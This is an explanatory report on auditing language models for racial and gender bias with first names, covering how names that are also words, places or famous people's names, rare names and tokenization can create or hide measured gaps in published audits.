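# Controlling for name ambiguity when auditing language models for racial and gender bias with first names

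## What a first-name audit tests and what it assumes

A first-name audit tests a language model for racial or gender bias. The researcher writes a request that includes a first name, such as a question about what salary to offer a job candidate, and records the model's output. Then the researcher changes only the name and asks again. If the outputs differ on average between names that mostly Black Americans have and names that mostly white Americans have, or between women's names and men's, the researcher interprets the difference as bias.

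The test is easy to run and resembles real use. It also usually works on models that decline to answer when a prompt states someone's race, because the prompt contains only a name. Its weak point is the assumption that if changing the name changes the output, race or gender is the cause.

### From résumés to prompts

First-name audits take their design from labor economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and varied the applicant's name. White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to very large American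 firms. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

A name is an imperfect signal of race even for a human reader. Keita and colleagues point out that it also suggests education, income and citizenship.

With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the résumé, and a number or a yes or no takes the place of the callback. Because most models answer with some randomness, the researcher usually asks the same question many times. The result is a difference of averages:

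gap = average output over the names of group A − average output over the names of group B

Because the rest of the prompt is the same on both sides, the subtraction isolates the effect of replacing one set of written strings with another. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) say that their audit identifies the effect of names. They offer it as possible evidence of disparate impact, the American legal term for a practice that burdens one group more than another without a sound justification. They do not offer it as proof that a model acts on race itself.

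### One audit in full

Salinas and colleagues started from sociologist S. Michael Gaddis's survey of which names Americans perceive as Black or white. They chose the 40 first names that respondents agreed on most, ten for each combination of race and gender, such as Emily and Claire, Lakisha and Tamika, Matthew and Hunter, and Jamal and DeAndre. They gave the Black names the surname Washington and the white names the surname Becker. Their racial comparison therefore changes the surname as well as the first name, and Washington is also the name of a city and a state. Their gender comparison doesn't have this problem because the surnames don't vary by gender.

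The prompts covered five scenarios: buying something from the named person, predicting the winner of a chess match, estimating a candidate's chances in an election, ranking a new athlete and making a first salary offer. Variations within the scenarios, such as buying a bicycle, a car or a house, brought the total to 14 situations. Each situation had three versions, making 42 prompts. The low-context version gave no details, the high-context version added a description, and the numeric version also supplied a reference figure, such as the resale value of the bicycle. The main model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, answered each prompt 100 times for each of 40 names, producing 168,000 responses.

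The purchase scenario shows the pattern best. These are the average opening offers that GPT-4 recommended, first for sellers with Black names and then for sellers with white names, as Salinas and colleagues report them:

| Item | Low context | High context | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
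| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

In the low-context prompts, which gave no further detail, the model valued a white man's bicycle at $226 and a Black woman's at $61. Adding a description to the prompt nearly closed the gap for the bicycle and the car but opened one for the house. Adding a number closed the gap for the bicycle and nearly closed it for the house, but the gap for the car grew from $24 to $146, about 1 percent of the price. A number opened a much larger gap in one election prompt, about a city council race. The low-context version gave candidates with white names and those with Black names the same 43 percent chance, while the numeric version gave them 52 and 45 percent. Some gaps favored Black names instead. The model ranked basketball players with Black names higher, and its low-context salary offers to software developers with Black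 names were also higher.

The confidence intervals around these averages are narrow mainly because the researchers repeated the prompts many times. Asking about Jamal 100 times gives a more precise average for Jamal, but it doesn't show how the model treats names the researchers left out. Salinas and colleagues partly addressed this problem by plotting the average for each name separately. The Black names did systematically worse than the white names outside the sports prompts, which they had designed to favor Black athletes, so one or two unusual names did not produce the overall result.

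### What later audits find

Those figures describe a model from late 2023 and are out of date. GPT-4o, which followed in 2024, had already narrowed the low-context bicycle gap to $150 against $181.

The change since then is largest in hiring. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in first and last name and asked whether to advance each one to a phone screen. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one of at most 3.01 points in favor of Black names, and either favored women or showed no gender gap. A single 2023 model is too little evidence for a general claim about model generations, but favoring white and male names is clearly no longer the default.

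Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men in the experiment by Keita and colleagues. Five models each read 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, and the male version got a higher average estimate under every model and recruiter role, by 1 to 3 percent. However, the versions differed in honorifics, pronouns and descriptive wording as well as names. When the descriptive wording was kept the same, the name, honorific and pronouns together still raised the male estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. The type of question also seems to matter a great deal. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) had already found that the same two models could favor either women or men. When asked to pick one of eight candidates, GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations. When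 asked to set a salary for a given biography, it mostly offered women slightly less than men.

In chatbots, the name usually belongs to the user, which raises a separate question about fairness toward that user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own models, calls this "first-person fairness". The study replayed real requests while varying the name in the chatbot's stored memory. One request was for five simple projects for "ece". With the name Anthony in memory, about 95 percent of the answers concerned electrical and computer engineering. With Ashley, roughly half concerned early childhood education. Across 100,000 chats, the study found no significant difference in the quality of responses. It also used another model to identify pairs of answers that together expressed a harmful gender stereotype. After subtracting the pairs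 that ran the opposite way, which arise by chance, the average rate was a fraction of 1 percent.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, also put names into a memory line in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Black and white names produced almost the same answers. Dialect and explicit statements of race often produced racial gaps in the answers where names did not.

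The gaps now in dispute are mostly small, a few percentage points or less. A handful of badly chosen names could quite easily produce, hide or reverse a difference of half a point, though they could hardly have produced an $80 difference on a bicycle.

### How names get their labels

A first name has a demographic association, not a race. This association is the share of the name's bearers who belong to a given group, and researchers take it from registries.

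For gender, American studies mostly use the baby-name records of the Social Security Administration, which count births by name, sex and year. The calculation is a simple proportion:

P(gender | name) = births of that gender with the name / all births with the name

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee et al., 2024) gives the example of five girls and fifteen boys named Harry in one year, which makes the name 25 percent female and 75 percent male. The share changes over time. In the same records, Victory was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and neutral by 2016.

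Birth records of this kind do not list race, so the racial shares come from other sources. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names from mortgage applications, with the share of each name's bearers in each of six racial and ethnic groups. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses voter files from six Southern states and covers 136,000 first names. Neither dataset is a random sample of Americans. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* shows that the mortgage data contain too many white and Asian people and too few Black and Hispanic people compared with the census.

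A skewed registry can put a name on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a registry lists 100 applicants with a given name, 70 Black and 30 white, so the Black share is 0.70. If the registry contains half as many Black people as it should, the corrected counts are 140 and 30, and the share rises to 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, a study would reject the name on the raw counts but accept it on the corrected ones.

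Nghiem and colleagues, for example, built a list of 320 names from the voter files and the mortgage data. They started with the voter files and dropped every name that appeared fewer than 200 times. They labeled a name male or female by whichever gender accounted for at least half of its births. Then they drew names at random from those with a racial share of 0.9 or more, aiming for 40 male and 40 female names each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. There were too few names for Hispanic men and for Asian men and women, so they added more from the mortgage data, accepting Asian names with a share above 0.8. Eloundou and colleagues later reused the list for their chatbot study, so any flaw in it affects more than one audit.

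The racial cut-off is strict, while the gender cut-off is loose enough that a name with 51 percent female births counts as a woman's name. Both are based on the people who have the name, as is the minimum of 200 appearances, which filters by registry frequency (the number of people with the name in official records). None of these filters accounts for what the written string means in ordinary text, where the model learned it.

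### Three assumptions

A corpus is a large collection of text, and a model's training corpus is the text it learned from. A model takes in text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which may be a single token, while Emilee becomes two, "Emi" and "lee".

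A named-entity recognizer is a program that marks the names in a text and labels each as a person, place, organization or other type, relying largely on context. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), nearly half of the "person" labels that a recognizer assigned in MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search text, were wrong.

To read a gap between two groups of names as racial or gender bias, a researcher has to assume three things:

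1. The model reads the string as a person's name.
2. The model has learned the name's demographic association.
3. The compared names differ in nothing else that matters to the output.

Audits seldom check whether the model treats the string as a name, perhaps because this is obvious to a human reader. In a sentence about buying a bicycle from someone, the model probably treats the word after "from" as a seller. It is much less clear whether the word's other uses in the training corpus still affect the model's output.

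Direct tests give reason to doubt that models have learned these associations. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race from the same prompts they had used to request advice, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. When the prompt said that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.3 percent of the time. When the prompt contained only a Black-associated name, it answered correctly between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the time, depending on the list of names, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so at most 11.2 percent of the time. These guesses are an imperfect measure of what a model has learned, since it may answer "unknown" even when it has learned the association. Still, where the inferred race had a significant effect on the advice, that effect was larger than the effect of the race the researchers meant to signal. An audit may therefore find no gap because the model is fair or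 because it only weakly associates the names with race.

The assumption that the names differ in nothing else is the hardest to satisfy. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank with one of two first names, 300,000 times in all. Gender influenced the choice most, followed by the name's age, its popularity and, last, race. If popularity affects the output more than race does, a racial comparison between popular and unpopular names is unreliable. Names also differ in tokenization, which is why Nayeem and Rafiei warn that "matched names are not necessarily matched inputs".

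Such a difference does not always spoil an audit. If popular names are equally common in both groups and popularity has the same effect in each, that effect cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, leaving only some extra noise. If one group has more popular names, the comparison is distorted. The same is true of names with a second meaning.

### Two things called ambiguity

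Researchers use the word "ambiguous" for two largely unrelated problems. The first is uncertainty about the bearer's gender or race. Gender-neutral names belong to both women and men, and many names belong to people of several races. Researchers measure this ambiguity with registries and remove it with cut-offs of 0.8 or 0.9. You et al. found that most models labeled male and female names correctly more than 80 percent of the time, but gender-neutral names less than 40 percent of the time.

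The other is uncertainty about whether the string names a person at all. April is also a month, Charlotte is also a city, and a hunter is someone who hunts. This report is about this second kind of uncertainty, and "ambiguous name" will always mean a name that has it. A name can have both problems, as Jordan does, or only one. Charlotte has only the second. It counts as a woman's name under any cut-off an audit is likely to use, but birth records count only babies, so they don't show that Charlotte is also a city in North Carolina.

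## How names that are also words or places distort the result

A model learns about Charlotte the woman and Charlotte the city from the same nine letters. An audit is interested only in the woman, but putting Charlotte into the prompt brings in whatever the model has learned about the city as well. Many first names have a double use of this kind:

| Kind of name | Examples | Common other use |
|---|---|---|
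| Month | April, May, June | A date |
| Place | Charlotte, Austin, Georgia | A city, state or country |
| Ordinary word | Grace, Hunter, Ginger | A quality, a person who hunts, a spice |
| Surname or institution | Parker, Cornell | A family, a university |
| Famous bearer | Donald, Hillary | One particular politician |

Capitalization helps identify only some ambiguous names. "Hunter" in the middle of a sentence is probably a name, because the ordinary word would be lower-case there, and most tokenizers give the two forms different tokens. Capitalization doesn't help with "April" or "Charlotte", because the month and the city are capitalized too.

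Parker and Donald are less typical cases. Parker is also a surname, and a mention of the surname reveals little about who has Parker as a first name, since it may refer to a woman called Susan Parker. Donald is a problem because so many mentions of the name refer to the same man, although it is not strictly ambiguous, since the string nearly always refers to a person.

A name that is also a word or place can cause three errors. The other meaning may affect the model's output even when the model treats the string as a person's name. The model may misinterpret the string as something other than a name. And a researcher who counts how often the string appears in a corpus may overestimate how well the model has learned the name.

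### The other meaning colors the output

A model starts with the same list of numbers for a token wherever the token appears, then adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding words. If the adjustment is incomplete, the numbers for a woman's name that is also the name of a city could still partly represent the city, even in a sentence that is plainly about the woman.

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) described "semantic leakage", in which a word in the prompt influences the output despite having no logical bearing on it. They gave a Llama 2 model the opening "His name is Ocean. His friend lives in a" and got "houseboat". When the name was Cedar, the friend lived in a treehouse. A Llama 3 model wrote that Mercedes's friend collects Mercedes cars and that Forest's friend gardens.

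The Ocean prompt identifies Ocean as a name, so misreading is an unlikely explanation for the houseboat. Neither that wording nor the capital letter kept the word's ordinary meaning from affecting the output.

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the suspect word and used software to score how close each output was in meaning to that word. The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the output was closer when the prompt included the word, with ties counting half. If the word had no influence, the rate would be about 50%. Across 109 varied prompts and 13 models from OpenAI and Meta, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

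They also asked GPT-4o for short stories about children with 23 different names. Leak rates were 60.9, 76.1 and 78.7 on three similarity measures. The story about Coral was set in a seaside town and included a basket of seashells and friendly crabs. This is weaker evidence than the houseboat example, because a human author who names a character Coral may well put her by the sea too.

Smaller models also show the effect. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One model completed a sentence about a student named Ivory by giving "white" as the student's favorite color. For 60 prompts containing color-related names or set phrases, the leak rate averaged 64 on one measure and 67 on the other. Some of these prompts use idioms such as "rose-colored glasses" instead of names, so the averages don't isolate the effect of names.

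A word can influence what a model says about a person it doesn't describe. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) told models that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favorite food. All nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, still leaked at rates above 50, and four leaked more than when both the koalas and the food concerned the same person. This suggests that a word's presence alone can bring its associations into the output, so making it clear that Hunter is a job applicant may not remove the association with hunting.

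Chen and colleagues found the same effect with gender. When someone walked past a stereotypically feminine place, such as a flower shop, models called that person female 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent when someone walked down the street. They did not test words that double as names, but the same effect could distort an audit. Hunting is stereotypically masculine, and Hunter is mostly a man's name. If Hunter gets a more "masculine" answer than Emily, the cause could be the name's association with men or its association with hunting.

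The size of such an effect in an audit is unknown. A leak rate measures how often the output moves toward the word, not how far. Gonen and colleagues also prompted models for foods, hobbies and stories, which leave much more room for association than a salary offer does. The words they chose have vivid meanings, and Parker or Austin would probably leak less than Coral.

### When one bearer dominates the name

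A famous person can affect a name much as a second meaning does. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) showed this in *You are grounded!* using models from 2018 and 2019. They gave each model a text that ended in a first name and looked at the word with the highest probability of coming next.

Given only the name "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 71 percent probability of coming next. The probability was 99 percent when the name followed an opening about a CNN report, and still 34 percent when it followed "I want to introduce you to my best friend". For other names, the prediction depended more on context. GPT-2 followed "Marco" with "Rubio" in the news prompt and with "Polo" in a biography prompt.

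GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, completed far more names with politicians' surnames than the original GPT, which was trained on fiction. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same list of names because one was trained on more news.

Shwartz and colleagues then had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a", and 50 for each of more than a hundred other names. They removed the name from the continuations and trained a classifier to tell which of two names of the same gender each had come from, with a score of 1 meaning perfect separation. For the largest GPT-2, Bernie scored 0.97 and Donald 0.92, against an average of 0.55.

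Some names that don't belong to politicians also scored high. Virginia was among the ten most recognizable names for seven of the eight models, and Irma, the name of a 2017 hurricane, was among them for two. Shwartz and colleagues attribute this to the names' other meanings. They don't comment on XLNet-base, whose two most recognizable names were Grace and Rose, but the same explanation seems likely.

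A sentiment classifier also rated the largest GPT-2 model's continuations as more negative for Donald (0.55) than for the average name (0.33). An audit that used Donald as an ordinary white man's name would have recorded some of the model's associations with Donald Trump as an effect of race or gender.

Names also affected question answering. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short texts about two people and checked whether swapping the two names changed a model's answer. With RoBERTa-large trained on a standard reading test, the answer changed in 9.8 percent of cases overall and in 34.6 percent of those involving the name Hillary. When the same model was trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use names generically, the answer changed in only 2.5 percent of cases. So the problem depends on training and can shrink a great deal. These percentages describe older models and don't carry over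 to current ones.

### The model misreads the string

Misreading is easiest to study when a model's explicit task is to find names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models this task because companies use such models to remove personal information from text.

One study tested models on about 12,000 real names, such as Italys, that differ by exactly one letter from the name of a place, organization, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Each name appeared in five two-sentence texts that would make sense for either a person or a thing. In one text, someone finds traces of Adomite at a work site, and the next sentence mentions a culprit. Adomite is a surname, but models labeled it a substance, probably because it resembles the mineral adamite. For comparison, the study used the 100 most popular American boys' names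 and the 100 most popular girls' names of the past century.

The table gives recall, the percentage of names that a model reported as names, for seven of the models. The average covers all five types.

| Model | Like a place | Like an organization | Like a mineral | Average | Popular names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98 | 65 | 58 | 82 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98 | 46 | 61 | 78 | 99.6 |
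| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 68 | 47 | 78 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 76 | 60 | 78 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 59 | 12 | 62 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 67 | 10 | 57 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 47 | 3 | 47 | 96.2 |

Every model did worse on the unusual names, and the same name often got different labels in different texts. Newer generations generally had higher recall, so current models probably misread fewer names than the ones tested.

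People also found the texts difficult. Pham and colleagues surveyed 204 people about names that the models often got wrong. Respondents recognized 66 percent of these names as referring to people, compared with 97 percent of common names. Some of the models' mistakes are therefore reasonable guesses about unclear texts.

Pham and colleagues wanted cases with one correct answer, so they removed every name that exactly matched a known place or thing, including April and Charlotte, from their set of 12,000. It is hard to say how this affects the result. A model might mistake Charlotte for a place more often than Italys, because Charlotte is a real city and Italys only resembles the name of a country, or less often, because Charlotte is far more familiar as a woman's name.

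Austin and Virginia make up 1 percent of the 200 popular names. GPT-5-mini missed only 0.4 percent of popular names, so it must have recognized these two as people in most of the texts.

A second experiment was less reassuring. Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to summarize what people use Claude models for, and Claude is instructed to leave personal information out of the summaries. Popular names still appeared in 7.6 percent of them, mostly names that are also places or organizations, such as Austin and Virginia, while the unusual names appeared in only 3.9 percent on average. But Claude is also instructed to leave out locations and all other proper nouns, so it should have removed Austin even if it took the name for a city. The leaked names therefore don't prove that Claude misread them.

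In most first-name audits, models probably rarely mistake a name for a word or place. A request to write to Hunter about a job application leaves little doubt that Hunter is a person. The risk is greater when the prompt gives less context, as in the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues. They drew names at random from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s, a pool that includes April, Charlotte and Hunter, and they don't describe filtering out names that are also words or places. In one item, the model had to choose which of two names best fit the sentence "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". American tax returns are due in April, so a model might choose April over Heather for that reason alone, whether it mistook the name for the month or was only influenced by the association. The result would still count as evidence about age, gender or race.

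### The string count overstates familiarity

The researcher introduces the third error. To compare only names that the model has seen about equally often, a researcher may count how often each capitalized string appears in a corpus.

Suppose two women's names each appear 100,000 times. One refers to a person in 95,000 of those cases. The other is also a city and refers to a person in only 30,000. By string count the names match perfectly, yet the model has had less than a third as many chances to learn about the second one as a name. (The figures are invented, but the problem is the same for any name with a common second use.)

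Bhetwal and colleagues found that models tend to favor popular names. If the names in group B are less familiar than they look, a preference for familiar names may appear in the audit as a preference for group A.

Bhetwal and colleagues measured popularity by births, which avoids this mistake but doesn't show how often a name appears in a model's training text. To measure that, a researcher has to separate uses of the name for people from its other uses, usually with a named-entity recognizer, which also makes mistakes.

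Even if a count of "Donald" included only references to people, it would be misleading. Shwartz and colleagues used a list of media mentions that has 2.8 million for Donald Trump. These mentions give a model plenty of information about him but very little about people named Donald in general.

### How ambiguity creates or hides a gap

An effect on individual names distorts the comparison between groups only under certain conditions. Suppose an audit asks a model to rate candidates on a numerical scale. The model has no racial bias at all, but the other meaning of an ambiguous name adds 0.4 points to the rating. In group A, 30 percent of the names are ambiguous, and in group B 5 percent are. The extra points raise the two averages by different amounts:

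group A: 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12

group B: 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

false gap = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10

The audit reports that the model favors group A by 0.10 points. More generally, if the effect is the same size in both groups:

measured gap = true gap + effect of the other meaning × (ambiguous share in A − ambiguous share in B)

Repeating the questions doesn't remove this error, and neither does adding more names from the same two unequal pools. In small audits, the groups' shares of ambiguous names can also differ by chance. With ten names per group, a single ambiguous name is 10 percent of the group.

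As with popularity, the effect cancels if both groups have the same share of ambiguous names and the effect is the same size in each. It also largely cancels if some of the other meanings raise an applicant's rating, as Grace may, and others lower it, as Rusty may. The ambiguous names then add noise but little bias.

Ambiguity can also hide a real gap. Suppose the model truly rates group A 0.5 points higher than group B, but a fifth of group A's names carry no group signal, because the model reads them as something else or has learned little about who has them. If the model rates those names like group B's, only four-fifths of the names show the difference:

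measured gap = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

If it rates them halfway between the two groups instead, the measured gap is 0.45.

Balancing the share of ambiguous names across the groups doesn't remove this distortion. If a fifth of the names in each group don't signal race or gender, and the model rates all of those names alike, a gap of 0.5 still shrinks to 0.4. An audit can therefore underestimate the bias even when its groups are perfectly matched.

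*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) may have been affected by names that are also words or places. The study asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some prompts stated the person's race and gender, while others signaled them with a name and pronouns. A language model supplied the first names, ten for each combination of race and gender.

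Tamkin and colleagues asked people to identify race and gender from the names. The raters got the gender right for about 90 percent or more of the men's and women's names but for only 39 percent of the non-binary ones. The researchers suspect that names such as "Ocean" were ambiguous or unfamiliar to the raters. For Black names, such as Jada Williams, the raters got the race right 58 percent of the time.

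Claude 2.0 favored non-binary and non-white people when the prompt stated their gender and race. When the prompt gave only names and pronouns, the effect was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues say that the less recognizable names in their prompts may be part of the reason.

Ocean is a complicated example because it is an ordinary word and also gives little indication of gender, as would most names one could pick for a non-binary person. The study doesn't separate these two problems. The raters were human, and Claude, which could also use the pronouns, may have drawn different conclusions from the same names.

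### Ambiguous names in a published list

The distortion depends on how unevenly ambiguous names are distributed across the groups, which readers can check when a study publishes its names. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) list all 300 names they used in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They asked five models to write emails telling job applicants the hiring decision, without telling the models what to decide, and compared how often each group was accepted. They used 820 versions of the request and collected up to 756,000 emails per model.

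An and colleagues started with names that appear more than 1,000 times in voter-file data and also occur in American birth records. They assigned each name the race and gender of most people who have it. Then they ranked the names in each group by the share of bearers who belong to that race and kept the top 50. The procedure doesn't filter out names that have other meanings, so the list includes Dixie, Ginger, Holly, Buddy, Hunter, Tanner, Marquis and Roosevelt.

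In the table below, a name counts as a word if it is spelled the same, ignoring capitals, as a familiar English word, including words for nationalities. It counts as a place if it shares its spelling with a country, a large region or a city of at least half a million people.

| Group | Words | Places | Total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Beau, Buddy, Cooper, Dusty, Griffin, Heath, Hunter, Jack, Lane, Reed, Rusty, Scot, Tanner | none | 13 |
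| White women | Abbey, Ginger, Heather, Holly, Sue | Dixie | 6 |
| Black women | Ebony, Essence, Precious, Queen | Ashanti, Valencia | 6 |
| Black men | Marquis, Marquise | none | 2 |
| Hispanic women | Aura | Guadalupe | 2 |
| Hispanic men | German | Santiago | 2 |

That makes 31 of the 300 names, and 13 of them belong to white men, probably partly because of the fashion for using the names of trades as first names, such as Cooper, Hunter and Tanner.

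Deciding which names to count is a matter of judgment. The count leaves out less familiar words, such as bailey, colleen, gage and tucker. It also leaves out names that are mainly surnames or institutions, such as Parker and Cornell, and names associated mainly with one famous person, such as Roosevelt, Shaquille and Aretha.

Counting Spanish words would make the biggest difference. Ten more of the Hispanic women's names would qualify: Alba, Alondra, Amparo, Blanca, Caridad, Dulce, Esmeralda, Flor, Luz and Milagros. That would bring their total to 12, close to the total for white men. Among the Hispanic men's names, Santos means "saints" and Julio means "July". Gonen and colleagues give some reason to count Spanish words. They found that meanings also leak between languages, from Chinese or Hebrew into English, though they did not test Spanish.

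The imbalance affects one of the study's main comparisons. Overall, white men's names had the highest acceptance rates and Hispanic men's names the lowest. By the English count, 26 percent of the white men's names are ambiguous and 4 percent of the Hispanic men's, a difference of 22 percentage points. Dividing the gap in acceptance rates by 0.22 gives the effect that an average ambiguous name would need to have in order to produce the whole gap by itself:

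| Model | White men accepted | Hispanic men accepted | Gap in points | Effect needed per ambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 33.14% | 30.38% | 2.76 | 12.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 57.16% | 54.90% | 2.26 | 10.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.11% | 24.45% | 0.66 | 3.0 points |

An effect of 10 or 12 points from being called Tanner or Rusty is hard to believe, because it would be about three times the largest gap between racial and gender groups in any model's overall acceptance rates, which was 3.78 points. The gaps for Llama 2 and Mistral therefore probably have another main cause, which may well be the ethnic association that An and colleagues set out to measure. An effect of 3 points is easier to believe, so the small GPT-3.5 gap is weaker evidence of that association.

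The 31 names may have distorted the study's result, but counting them doesn't establish whether they did. An and colleagues could test this by recalculating the acceptance rates without those names, which would require no new emails.

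## How rare names distort the result

Even if An and colleagues recalculated their acceptance rates without the 31 ambiguous names, the remaining names would still differ in how often they appeared in the models' training text. A rare name is occasionally used for people in that text, while an unknown name is used for people so seldom that the model has probably learned no association with it.

Rare names can distort a comparison much as ambiguous names do. If one group has more rare names, a model's reaction to unfamiliar names can look like racial or gender bias. If the model hasn't learned which group a name belongs to, the measured gap between groups is smaller than the real one.

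Rarity and ambiguity have to be handled together because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Suppose a researcher excludes rare names by keeping only those whose capitalized string appears at least 10,000 times in a corpus. Precious may pass because many sentences begin with "Precious metals", while a name that is just as common among people but has no other meaning may fail. The filter therefore favors ambiguous names. If the researcher removes those too, some groups may have few names left.

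### Which groups have rarer names

The most detailed counts come from Wolfe and Caliskan's *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (2021). They matched Tzioumis's list of names from mortgage applications with American births in 1990, which left 3,757 names. They assigned each name the race most common among its bearers and the gender with more births.

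They studied four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. Most of the original training corpora are not public, so they counted how often each name appears in copies and reconstructions: a collection of free online books, a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, a re-creation of GPT-2's web pages called OpenWebText, and C4, the web text behind T5. The table gives the median count for each group in three of these corpora. The last column is the percentage of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

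| Group | Names | Wikipedia | OpenWebText | C4 | Whole in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 28,455 | 13,593 | 163,014 | 62% |
| Black men | 32 | 21,857 | 12,138 | 125,743 | 56% |
| Asian men | 263 | 10,102 | 4,172 | 66,661 | 33% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 8,384 | 2,215 | 30,760 | 33% |
| White women | 1,621 | 5,968 | 2,142 | 41,710 | 31% |
| Asian women | 156 | 5,660 | 1,458 | 32,257 | 22% |
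| Hispanic women | 189 | 3,372 | 679 | 13,149 | 12% |
| Black women | 37 | 1,566 | 1,034 | 16,843 | 8% |

White men's names have the highest median frequency in every corpus, and women's names have a lower median than men's names of the same race. The differences by race are less consistent. Black men's names are nearly as frequent as white men's, and in Wikipedia, Asian women's names are nearly as frequent as white women's.

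The figures for Black names rest on only 69 names. The mortgage data contain too few Black people, and a name common among Black men counts as white if even more white men have it. The distinctive names that auditors prefer, such as Lakisha or DeAndre, may be much rarer than these medians suggest.

These are apparently string counts, since Wolfe and Caliskan describe no step that separates people from months, cities or ordinary words. They did remove public figures such as Taylor Swift, but only from the Reddit sentences they used to test the models. The counts for individual names are therefore less reliable than their median. A median is fairly robust to this problem because inflating a count already above it doesn't change it.

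Even so, the differences are large enough to matter. Suppose a model has no racial or gender bias but rates an applicant 0.2 points higher for every tenfold increase in the frequency of the applicant's name. (The 0.2 is invented.) With the Wikipedia medians for white men and Black women, the audit would report roughly this gap:

false gap = 0.2 × log₁₀(28,455 / 1,566) ≈ 0.2 × 1.26 ≈ 0.25

A rating gap caused by unfamiliar names is misleading only as a measure of how the model responds to race and gender. A Black woman with a rare name would still get the lower rating, whatever the cause, so whether an audit should remove the effect of familiarity is a separate question.

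### Why tokenizers split rare names

Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into several tokens. GPT-2's builders made its vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two neighboring symbols that occurred together most often in the training text, until they had about 50,000 entries. A name therefore gets its own token only if it is frequent enough in that text.

Wolfe and Caliskan measured this link with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between a name's frequency and whether it is a single token was .835 for BERT, .792 for XLNet, .772 for GPT-2 and .630 for T5.

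A string count is the right measure for this purpose because the procedure ignores meaning. "April" can get its own token solely from its use as a month, so a single token shows that the string is common, but not that the model has learned it as a person's name.

One figure in the paper's table looks wrong. The table lists GPT-2 as keeping 54.1 percent of Black women's names whole, slightly more than the 53.5 percent for white men, but according to the text, white men's names are kept whole most often in every model. A misplaced decimal point is a likely cause, since 2 of the 37 names would be 5.4 percent.

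Tokenization depends on a name's length as well as its frequency. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) examined 5,748 names from voter files and also found that tokenizers keep white and male names whole more often. But the tokenizer that GPT-2 and RoBERTa use also kept many Asian names whole, probably because they are short, averaging 4.4 letters compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names. In 12 current tokenizers, Nayeem and Rafiei found that Black and Hispanic names were still less likely than white names to be kept whole, even after adjusting for registry frequency and length.

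A name can be a single token in one model and several tokens in another. An and Rudinger give the example of Nancy, which is one token in BERT but "N" and "ancy" in GPT-2. An audit that runs the same list of names through several models may therefore give them different inputs.
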